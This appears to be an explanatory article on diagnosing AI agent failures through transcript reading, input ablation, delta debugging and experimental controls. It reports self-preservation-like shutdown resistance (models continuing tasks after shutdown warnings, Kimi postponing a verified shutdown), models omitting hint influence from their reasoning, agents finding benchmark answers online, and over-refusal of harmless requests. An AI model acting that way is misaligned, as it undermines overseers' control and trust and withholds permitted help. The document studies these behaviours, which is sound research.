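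Xu and Gao then asked whether a high score on this benchmark requires any diagnosis. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book was not there. Recognising this mistake should require comparing the two steps. But a simple classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs by scoring the words of each step separately, without seeing the task or the rest of the run. It gave heavy weight to common words such as "already" and "now". It also found the faulty step in 95% of a second set of 3,276 runs by another agent, so the injected errors were evidently worded differently from the steps around them.

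ALFAgent's runs contain an even simpler clue to where the error is. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the injected error because of how the software resumed the run. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7–100%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while judges that had not been trained on the labels lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to rely on the missing reasoning, which would not mark the error in a developer's own failures.

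Natural failures may lack such clues. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural failures, a classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Both were right in 50.3% of cases overall, but only because of the benchmark's mix of failures. The injected and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, however. Among tasks of one kind, the gap between the classifier's detection rates for injected and natural errors shrank to 12.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

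### Information that judges do not report

A judge model that gives the wrong answer may still encode the mistake in its internal activity. In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues compared the answers of seven small open models with the results of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes identified the labelled step more often than the best of three prompting methods did, for every model and on both parts of Who&When. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the probe identified 47.6% of the labelled steps in the generated systems and 28.6% in the hand-built one, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt.

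Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain more information about the failure than their answers do. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe could have learned how labelled steps are usually worded, or where in a run they usually fall, as Xu and Gao's classifiers did. The large 2026 models in the table above reached accuracy similar to that of the probes by answering the question directly. A probe that matched every label would also reproduce all the labels' mistakes.

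### What the transcript leaves out

Neither a better judge nor a probe can help if the transcript omits the cause. The path from the model that requests an action to the tool that performs it may include several pieces of software, any of which can alter the request. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures, of which human labelers attributed 56 to this path and 46 to the model. A judge that read the whole log attributed 97 of the 102 to the model, so it must have been wrong about at least 51 of the 56 failures that began on the path.

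The transcript did not record what each piece of software had received, so the model's request was the only possible cause of the failure that a reader could see. A protocol designed to check the path agreed with the human labels much better than the judges taken from Who&When did. On kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the protocol scored 0.77 and none of the judges scored above 0.04.

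### Types of failure

People who read transcripts often sort failures into types without identifying the step that failed. Cemri and colleagues developed one widely used scheme, MAST, in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST comes with more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The labels describe what went wrong in a run overall. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) left MAST out of its tests because the MAST annotations do not include the step that failed or the underlying reason.

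Tallying failure types has the same weakness as logging only failures, because successful runs contain mistakes too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for specific behaviours in 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. On two of them, SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. A judge should therefore read successful runs as well, with the outcome hidden.

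Comparing successes with failures is better, but it still shows only an association. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that explicitly checked their results, for instance by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Runs in which the agent corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. In their chart captions, they describe these behaviours as "correlated" with success, but in the text they state that checking increases the chance of success. The evidence supports only the correlation, because the transcripts came from 36 combinations of model and software, and a stronger model may both check more and solve more. An agent that gets stuck early may also have no result to check. Comparing the same agent's success rate with and without an instruction to check its work would test the causal claim.

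The researchers also inspected a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This tests whether an agent did what the judge reported, such as breaking an instruction, but it can't establish that this behavior caused the run to fail.

### The model's own explanation

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can also ask a model afterwards why it did something. Neither kind of explanation is proof of what caused the behavior. Even if the shop's assistant wrote "the note shows that we refunded this customer before, so I will do it again", the note might not have caused the refund.

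A model's explanation of its answer is more text from the same model, and it can leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer after being given the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

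The experiment could expose these omissions because the researchers intervened, comparing answers with and without the hint. Someone who had only the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect. A transcript can also mention an input that didn't affect the answer. For example, the shop's assistant might cite the note in a reply it would have given anyway, and only running the ticket without the note would reveal this.

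Judge models rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao deleted this reasoning from ALFAgent's transcripts, the three judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The injected errors often appear in the reasoning, so the reasoning is good evidence on that benchmark. But if an agent's reasoning omits something that influenced the agent, a judge that depends on the reasoning will probably miss it.

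### Readings as hypotheses

Reading transcripts is inexpensive and turns up things nobody thought to measure, which is the best argument for doing it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluations need it to be valid, and Kapoor and colleagues' experience supports this. After paying for a full set of runs on an airline support benchmark, they used automated reading and found that one agent's instructions contained examples from the test. They discarded that agent's results. Elsewhere, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. These findings concern what was present in a run, which researchers can check directly in a transcript.

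Reading transcripts can also suggest an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues noticed that one benchmark's task instructions were to return a blank answer if the information could not be found, while the agent's own software included an instruction to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Agents sometimes returned an explanation where the benchmark required a blank. A developer could remove one of the two instructions and see whether the errors stop. Without reading the transcripts, finding these conflicting instructions might have taken a long series of ablations.

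Judges diagnose failures better when they can run code as well as read transcripts. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which sorts failures on a software engineering benchmark into those caused by the agent and those caused by a defective task. Its judge can execute code, run tests and analyse error logs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computing environment. The best version had full sandbox access and reached a kappa of about 0.83, compared with 0.93 between human annotators. Running a test can show directly that a task is broken, but not how the agent would have behaved with different input.

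A judge's diagnosis can be useful even when judges are often wrong, as long as it is checked. A judge needs only one transcript, whereas FAMAS, the log-based method described earlier, needs 20 reruns to identify a likely cause. In Ma, Zhang and colleagues' system, a judge proposes a faulty step for each attempt within a failed run. The system then edits that step and continues the run to test the diagnosis.

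## Removing or replacing one input

An investigator who suspects an input after reading a log or transcript can test the suspicion by removing that input and running the system again. The hypothetical shop has two suspected inputs. One is the stored note, which appears in two thirds of the failed runs. The other is a line in the assistant's fixed instructions, "always leave the customer satisfied", which a developer noticed while reading transcripts. Every run contains that line, so the log has no runs without it for comparison.

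An input ablation has six steps:

1. Fix the failure criterion. The shop again counts forbidden refund promises.
2. Choose the tasks. The shop uses all 1,000 tickets in its log.
3. Hold everything else constant, including the model version, the other components, the sampling settings and the data that tools return.
4. Remove one component.
5. Run every task again, both with the component removed and with nothing changed.
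6. Compare the two failure rates.

Choosing only the 150 tickets that failed would be a mistake. In the log, 30% of disputed charges and 5% of other tickets fail. If tickets of the same type are equally hard, only about 38 of the 150 would fail again when rerun with nothing changed. Even a useless edit would then seem to prevent three quarters of the failures.

The third step takes some care. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) changed only the context and kept the model, the prompt that explains the tools, the sampling settings, the tools and the environment the same. It also recorded a hash (a short code that shows whether text has changed) of every prompt. With an agent, only the starting conditions can stay the same. Later differences in its actions and their results are part of the component's effect.

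The shop's (invented) results are:

| Condition | Failures in 1,000 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 150 | 15% |
| Notes removed | 150 | 15% |
| "Always leave the customer satisfied" removed | 60 | 6% |

Removing the notes leaves the failure rate at 15%, as the adjusted estimate from the log predicted. Each ticket keeps the same customer in the ablation, so the comparison isn't biased even if notes go mostly to polite customers. Removing the line about satisfaction cuts the rate from 15% to 6%, so the line accounts for 9 percentage points, more than half of the failures.

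Notes with an average effect of zero could still help on some tickets and do harm on others, or matter only together with another input. Before deleting the line for good, the shop should also check whether replies get worse in other ways without it, such as becoming curt.

Investigators sometimes remove several inputs in sequence. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build simple baseline methods for tasks from published studies, and scored their strength. The median score was 0.88 with the full paper and data, 0.82 without the paper's text, 0.62 when the training data was also cut to a few rows, and 0.17 when all the training data was removed as well. The model evidently relied much more on the data than on the text, although losing the data might have mattered less if the text had still been available.

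### Kinds of edit

Deletion is the simplest edit, but it changes several things at once. The context loses the component's meaning, its wording and its length. Other edits change fewer of these and answer different questions:

| Edit | Example for the shop's instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No line at all | Does the line make a difference? |
| Neutral replacement | "Always reply in complete sentences" | Is it the line's content, or would any instruction in that place do the same? |
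| Paraphrase | "Make sure every customer ends up happy" | Does the exact wording matter? |
| Correction | "Satisfy the customer as far as the refund policy allows" | Would a better version prevent the failures? |

A placebo edit replaces a line with neutral text that matches it in form or length. If deleting the line lowers the failure rate and paraphrasing it doesn't, the effect comes from the line's meaning rather than its wording.

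Sometimes a model fails because of how a request is worded. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that refuse harmless requests. A model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program, but answered when "terminate" replaced "kill". The two requests have the same meaning, so the word "kill" must have triggered the refusal. Rewriting such trigger phrases reduced wrongful refusals by an average of 69% on two benchmarks.

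Correction is the most practical edit, since it also tests a repair. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, examined 100 failed runs of MetaGPT, a system in which several agents write a program together. They attributed 83 of the failures to flawed intermediate outputs. When they corrected these by hand and ran the system again, 78 of the 83 runs succeeded. This doesn't prove that the flaws caused all 78 failures. A correction by hand adds good information as well as removing bad, so it could rescue a run that had gone wrong elsewhere. Some runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without correction.

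Investigators must also decide how much text to edit at once. Developers of multi-agent systems often remove a whole agent to see whether it matters. Lyu and colleagues object that one agent's output has several parts with different functions. Deleting MetaGPT's product manager, for instance, removes every field of its output, so it doesn't show which field mattered. Lyu and colleagues instead use a language model to put realistic errors into individual parts.

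### Necessity and sufficiency

An input is necessary for a failure if removing the input makes the failure go away, and sufficient if adding it to a clean run makes the failure appear. Because outcomes vary by chance, necessity and sufficiency are usually matters of degree. The shop's instruction is neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient, since 6% of runs fail without it and 85% succeed with it.

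An input can be sufficient to cause a failure without being necessary. If two help passages give the same outdated refund rule, either may be enough to make the model give a forbidden promise. In that case, removing only one will not prevent the failure.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure the two properties separately. They study context attribution, which scores each part of a context by its contribution to the response. Let A be the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The subscripts stand for the full context, no context, only the top-ranked passages, and everything except those passages:

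sufficiency = (A_only − A_none) / (A_full − A_none)

necessity = (A_full − A_except) / (A_full − A_none)

Both measures are fractions of the context's total benefit. With the open model Llama 3 8B, the passage that the TokenShapley method ranked highest recovered 46% of the benefit on its own. Removing that passage from the full context reduced the benefit by only 6%, probably because other passages contained much of the same information.

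The model's training can also make a passage unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage correctly stating that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage won't change the answer, so the passage gets a low score. They count this as an error because the passage does support the answer. For diagnosing a failure, though, the low score is correct. If the shop's model had learned an outdated refund rule in training, deleting a help page with the same rule would not stop the failures, but that would not show that the rule itself was harmless.

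### Searching a long context

When no part of the context is an obvious cause of the failure, an investigator can remove each part in turn and measure what changes. This method, called leave-one-out, is simple, but a context of 98 sentences needs 98 ablations.

Delta debugging is usually faster. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, developed it to find the part of an input that crashes an ordinary program. It splits the input in half, tests each half, and continues with a half that still causes the failure. Suppose the shop's assistant received eight help passages with a ticket, and failed whenever passage 7, which gives an outdated refund rule, was among them:

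| Test | Passages kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Success |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Failure |
| 3 | 5, 6 | Success |
| 4 | 7, 8 | Failure |
| 5 | 7 | Failure |

The method finds the passage that causes the failure in five tests. When only one of n parts causes the failure, the method needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, which is 6 for eight passages and 20 for 1,024. Leave-one-out would need 1,024 tests for 1,024 passages.

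If neither half fails on its own, the algorithm divides the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input without it. In one of Hildebrandt and Zeller's examples, the failure required three of eight parts together, and finding them took 19 tests. An input of n parts takes at most n² + 3n tests, or 88 for eight parts. When the search ends, removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear, although removing several at once might still leave a smaller failing input.

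Researchers now apply the method to text given to language models. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens the descriptions that help an agent choose among its skills, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removes unneeded worked examples from prompts. Zhou and colleagues used it to find the phrases that trigger refusals. Their search isolated "create misleading" in a refused question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise.

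These searches are less reliable when an input causes the failure only some of the time. For the search to identify passage 7, three of the five tests in the table must end in failure. If passage 7 caused a failure only 80% of the time, the probability of all three failures would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Each test therefore needs several runs, so the search saves fewer runs overall.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, took a statistical approach. Their method removes a random selection of sentences, leaving each in with a probability of one half, and computes the probability p that the model would still give its original response. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits the equation

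log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method uses a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This let it score 98 sentences with only 32 ablations in one example. When attackers' instructions were hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

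Computing p avoids sampling new replies, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Also, p can fall sharply without the failure rate falling, because the shop's assistant could still promise the same forbidden refund in other words. The equation assumes that the sentences' effects add together, so it can mislead when inputs act jointly.

Later methods mostly try to reduce the cost:

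- *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, partly by letting a smaller model discard unpromising passages first.
- *TracLLM* (2025) scores groups of texts, drops the unimportant groups and splits the rest. According to *AttnTrace* (2025), it still takes hundreds of seconds per response.
- AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses a model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier token. It learns from ablations which of these weights predict the effect of removing text.

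Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model on a text), the same number as 2,000 ContextCite attributions with 32 ablations each. After training, each attribution takes less than half the time of a forward pass, and AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many ablations for every response. But its scores only predict the effect of an ablation, so a developer should still remove the top-ranked passages and rerun the system.

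These rankings can be unreliable. In Trinh and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B, removing the passage TracLLM ranked highest eliminated 75% of the context's benefit, compared with 38% for ContextCite and AttriBoT. Yet removing TracLLM's top three passages eliminated only 38%. Either the two extra passages were misleading the model or the measurements are noisy.

### Inputs that never occur in use

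The main objection to ablation is that removing text can create an input unlike any the model receives in use. Suppose the shop deletes the result of an order lookup but keeps the assistant's next message, which quotes a delivery date from it. The date now has no source, and the assistant might fail for a reason that never arises with real customers. Searches make this more likely because they may remove half the context at once.

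Removing part of an input can also break the rest in ordinary software, but there it is easier to notice. When Hildebrandt and Zeller shortened a C program that crashed a compiler, many of the shorter versions were not valid C. Their method therefore allows a test result to be "unresolved" as well as a success or a failure. A language model will produce some reply to almost any text, so an edit that breaks the context may go unnoticed.

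One remedy is to remove complete units. Zhou and colleagues describe variants of delta debugging that follow the structure of a program or web page, so that what remains is still valid. For an agent, this could mean deleting a tool call together with its result and any later message that quotes it. Another remedy is to replace text with a realistic alternative, as Lyu and colleagues do. If deletion and several different replacements all change the failure rate in the same way, a broken context is unlikely to be the cause.

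The objection also matters less for some questions than for others. In the shop's log, 600 of the 1,000 runs had no note, so removing a note creates an ordinary context. Every logged run included the line about satisfaction, but the edited context is exactly what the assistant would receive if the shop deleted that line, so the result is a good guide for deciding whether to delete it. It is harder to draw conclusions about normal behaviour from contexts that lack a random half of their sentences, since nobody would use them.

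### Shutdown resistance

In 2025, changing an instruction helped to explain why some models had resisted being shut down in an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a warning that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

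OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. One interpretation was self-preservation. Another was that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had a task to finish and weren't told that shutting down mattered more. Palisade's explanation is that training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore difficult to interrupt.

If ambiguity caused the resistance, clearer instructions should reduce it. Telling the models to comply with a shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

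Thorstad also reports a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which told three models that complying meant continuing to request the next task. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This is evidence against a strong survival drive, but the clear instruction might have overridden a weaker one.

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs when the system prompt instructed it to allow shutdown, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. It never resisted in another 100 runs with wording modelled on DeepMind's. But the new wording changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so we can't tell from the replication which change mattered.

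Researchers still disagree about how much the original result shows. Thorstad argues that it comes from a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The second point understates how much other models resisted. Without an instruction to comply, o3 and GPT-5 resisted almost every time, and o4-mini sometimes resisted even with one. Palisade Research accepts that such experiments mostly show that a behaviour is possible, and reveal less about when and why it occurs. Changing the wording of the instructions had a large effect, but this doesn't show whether the models misunderstood what the user wanted or understood it and put the task first, since a clearer instruction could fix either problem.

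Newer models usually stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also ran tests without the check. These are the rates of non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

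| Model | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The versions without the check also lacked the description of the trusted operator and a reminder to verify the request, so the comparison measures the combined effect of removing all three. Some of the extra non-compliance may have been reasonable caution. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results, again without the check, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable stopped for one and Qwen for none.

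Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every refusal. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi verified a shutdown request and then postponed it on the grounds that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

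## Controls that rule out other explanations

Deleting the line "always leave the customer satisfied" cut the hypothetical shop's failure rate from 15% to 6%. But the deletion also shortened the context, moved every later line up and left one fewer instruction in the list, and any of these changes might have affected the replies. A control is a comparison condition that rules out another explanation of an effect, often by making the same incidental changes without changing the suspected cause.

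The shop runs its 1,000 tickets under five conditions (the figures are again invented):

| Condition | Failure rate | Explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited replay | 15% | The failures would have disappeared on a second attempt |
| Unrelated line of equal length removed | 14% | Removing any line would have helped |
| Target line removed | 6% | The line makes no difference |
| Target line replaced by a neutral one | 7% | The shorter context or the gap in the list prevented the failures |
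| Target line restored | 15% | Something else changed during the experiment |

The one-point gaps in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The neutral line, "Always reply in complete sentences", is a placebo edit in the same position, so the drop to 7% must come from the content of the original line. Researchers who edit a model's internal activity use random changes of equal size for the same purpose.

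The shop restores the target line last. If the model's provider had released a better version halfway through the experiment, the failure rate would have stayed low after the line came back. Restoring the line can also expose an editing mistake, such as a second line that someone deleted by accident.

### Running again with nothing changed

An unedited replay starts from the same point as the edited run but makes no changes. This control is especially important when investigators test only failed runs.

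Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, studied the small errors that teams of agents make during a run. They restored each run to the moment of an error and continued it twice, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a system called MathChat answered questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1% of the failed runs succeeded after an unedited replay and 42% after a correction. On GSMPlus, a set of maths problems, the figures were 42.1% and 49.4%. The 95% interval for the GSMPlus difference ran from −3.0 to 17.7 points, so the corrections may have had no effect there.

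Successful runs need the same control. Magentic-One, another team of agents, succeeded again in only 36.7% of its successful runs on the GAIA benchmark when it replayed them without any edit. Someone who planted a harmless error in those runs would have seen most of them fail and might have blamed the error. Some replays may also have failed because the original state was not restored perfectly.

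### Neutral messages

Replacing a component with neutral text can show that its wording matters less than it seems. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compared error messages that tools return to agents, using a generic notice as the neutral text. When an agent had used the wrong unit or format, the advice in the message made little difference. Agents recovered in 82% of trials after a message that named the correct next step, 83% after the generic notice, and 81% after a message that named a wrong step.

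The same comparison can also show where wording matters. When the agent lacked a permission, naming the login tool led to recovery in 53% of trials, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue."

### A placebo for failed tool calls

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) used several controls to explain why small models repeat tool calls that have just failed. Agent software normally adds the failed call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the mistake. Gumaan tested this assumption on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars.

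The experiment measured how likely a model was to write a particular wrong call before and after the context included a record of that call failing. The record made the call more likely in all six models. The log probability of the whole call rose by an average of 17.38 nats, or roughly one nat per token, where each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

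Two things could produce this rise: the presence of the call's text, and the message that it failed. Gumaan separated them with a neutral message, "Call recorded." Let p₀ be the probability of the call before the attempt, p_N its probability when the context contains the call and the neutral message, and p_E its probability when the context contains the call and the error message. Then

log p_E − log p₀ = (log p_N − log p₀) + (log p_E − log p_N)

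The first bracket is the effect of the call's text, which averaged 14.50 nats, and the second is the effect of marking the call as a failure, which averaged 2.84 nats. The text therefore accounted for 83% of the rise. The error message should have discouraged the call, but it made the call slightly more likely.

Gumaan used a placebo to test whether any failure in the context makes any plausible call more likely. The placebo record replaced the original wrong call with a different wrong call and its own genuine error message. The log-probability of the original wrong call was 13.71 nats lower than with the standard record. Gumaan ran this control on two of the models, in which the standard record had raised that log-probability by about 18.9 nats on average, so roughly 70% of the effect in these models depended on the exact call being in the context.

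Gumaan calls the placebo conservative because both wrong calls were altered versions of the same correct call and shared most of their tokens. A model that copied from the placebo would also become more likely to write the original wrong call. The effect of the specific text is therefore at least 13.71 nats, and an unrelated failed call would have been a cleaner placebo. The shop could make the same mistake by choosing "Always be generous to customers" as its neutral line, because failures would stay high and the original line would look less harmful than it was.

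Other controls dealt with length, position and wording:

- **Length:** The error message was longer than "Call recorded." With a neutral message padded to the same length, the effect of the call's text was 16.64 nats and the effect of marking it as a failure was 2.43.
- **Position:** Moving the failed call to an earlier place in the context lowered its probability by only 0.88 nats, so recency explains little of the effect.
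- **Wording:** Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 16.37 nats of the effect in the two models. The bare text "[attempt 1 failed]" removed 18.62, so the benefit did not come from a well-written description.

The length control supports the main result, though the comparison is inexact. The two effects should add up to the same total with either neutral message, but they sum to 17.3 nats with the short message and 19.1 with the padded one. The short-message figures are averages over all six models, so the padded version probably ran on different models or calls.

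Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks. With the standard record, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action. Deleting the failed attempt from the context raised this to 80%, because the software always chose the most probable token, so restoring the earlier context produced the same call. Replacing the call with a description lowered the rate from 31% to 16%, although with so few tasks this difference could be chance. These results don't show how large models behave, and the effect was already weaker in the larger models tested from each family.

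### The same words from another speaker

A source swap keeps the words and changes who appears to have said them. For example, the shop could move the text of a stored note into the customer's ticket to learn whether the assistant trusts the text more when it appears as a company record.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues used this method to study why models overlook their own mistakes. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model failed to correct it. They then asked the model to check its work, in some conditions after adding an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory.

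They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, and at least one of these sources significantly increased explicit corrections in 10 of them. In those 10, the most effective source raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. But adding a copy also repeats the claim, puts it at the end of the context and sets it apart from the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues therefore ran further controls with Qwen2.5-72B on 30 maths tasks:

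| What they added before asking for a check | Explicit corrections |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% |
| A copy inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| A copy set apart by brackets, a prefix or a plain tag | 33.3–40.0% |
| A copy in a system message with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| A copy in a system message with a memory tag | 70.0% |

The copy of the claim inside the model's reasoning rules out repetition and recency as the main explanation. Setting the claim apart accounts for up to 23 of the 53 points gained with the memory tag. The nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets, so the system role alone doesn't explain the remaining points, and the word "memory" must matter.

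Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to correct mistakes largely to how the software labels the claim. They have good evidence for this when the label is "memory". In the same setting, a plain user message raised corrections by 26.7 points, hardly more than the 23.3 points from a tag with no speaker. They ran the full set of controls on only one model and subject, so we don't know how much of the 93-point gain elsewhere came from the source itself.

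### A history of the same length

Deleting old messages changes both what an agent remembers and how long its context is. An investigator can separate these effects by replacing the old messages with invented ones of the same length.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, did this with models that played a trust game for up to 500 rounds. Each player could cooperate or defect, and mutual cooperation paid both of them more than mutual defection. Models that saw the last 80 rounds cooperated much less than models that saw only two. The cause could have been the long context or the record of past defections in it. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation:

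| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

Cooperation rose even though the history still had 80 rounds, so length alone can't explain the low rates. But the replacement history, a perfect record of cooperation, also gave the model an example to follow. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 50.8% of its choices when it saw only two real rounds, and in 97.4% when it also saw the invented ones. The invented rounds evidently encouraged cooperation as well as removing a reason to defect.

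A further control, in a different game, tested whether any tidy, invented history would have the same effect. The invented rounds included defections in proportions based on the real history. GPT-OSS then cooperated in 3.1% of its choices, compared with 41.8% after a purely cooperative history. Mistral cooperated in 28.8%, compared with 52.4%. The content of the invented rounds therefore mattered for these two models. Gemma almost always cooperated after either history.

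### Edits at the wrong step and planted causes

When an agent's run succeeds after a developer repairs one step, the same repair might have helped at any step. Suppose the shop's assistant misreads an order, and a developer adds the reminder "check whether this order is eligible" at that step. A control adds the same reminder at a different step. If it works equally well there, the original success is only weak evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. Placement matters because an early reminder stays in the context and may prevent the later mistake.

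In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a diagnosis by replaying the run with a repair written for the suspected step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, their experiments included placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step.

A positive control is a planted cause that the method must detect. It is most useful when an experiment shows no effect, as when the shop removed its stored notes and the failure rate stayed at 15%. The shop could plant a note in some tickets telling the assistant to approve every refund. If failures don't increase, the notes may never have reached the model, or the grader may be missing forbidden promises.

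Planting known faults can also show which causes a diagnostic method misses. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) planted faults at known points in agents that answer questions through a series of searches. When the fault was in the third search, two methods that tested repairs identified it in none of 35 cases and attributed the failure to an earlier search in 29. The methods could test only two searches per failure, so they never reached the third. On real failures, where the true cause is unknown, the same limit would have made early searches look like the usual cause.

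Passing a positive control shows only that a method can find causes like the planted ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed single fields in saved copies of an agent's state, and their check detected all 45 changes, but the check could not have detected a difference in anything the copies left out.

### Errors in grading

Grader bias can also produce an apparent effect. People who know which replies came from the edited instructions may judge them more kindly, so the shop should shuffle the replies from all five conditions and hide which condition produced each one. The same applies to a judge model, whose prompt should not mention the condition.

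Hiding the condition from whoever reads the replies isn't always possible. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model that had seen the claim as a memory might write that "the memory" was wrong, which reveals the condition.

Rule-based checks avoid this problem when a program can verify the outcome. Gumaan used no judge model, and counted a task as solved only if a program confirmed that the simulated office had reached the required state. The shop can use a program to check whether its policy allows a refund on each order, so the grader only has to decide whether the reply promises one.

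Even a flawed grader can be good enough for a comparison. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is

m = s × r + f × (1 − r) = f + (s − f) × r

If s and f are the same in both conditions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f). Suppose the shop's grader catches 90% of failures (s = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies (f = 0.05). It would report failure rates of 17.8% and 10.1% when the true rates are 15% and 6%. The measured difference is 7.7 points, close to the true 9. A grader like this makes effects look smaller, but it can't create an effect where none exists.

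That protection disappears if the edit changes the grader's error rate. Replies written under the instruction to satisfy customers might be warmer, and a grader might mistake warmth for a promise. If it wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable replies written with the instruction and 2% of those written without it, deleting the instruction would appear to prevent failures even if it prevented none. A person should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions from each condition.

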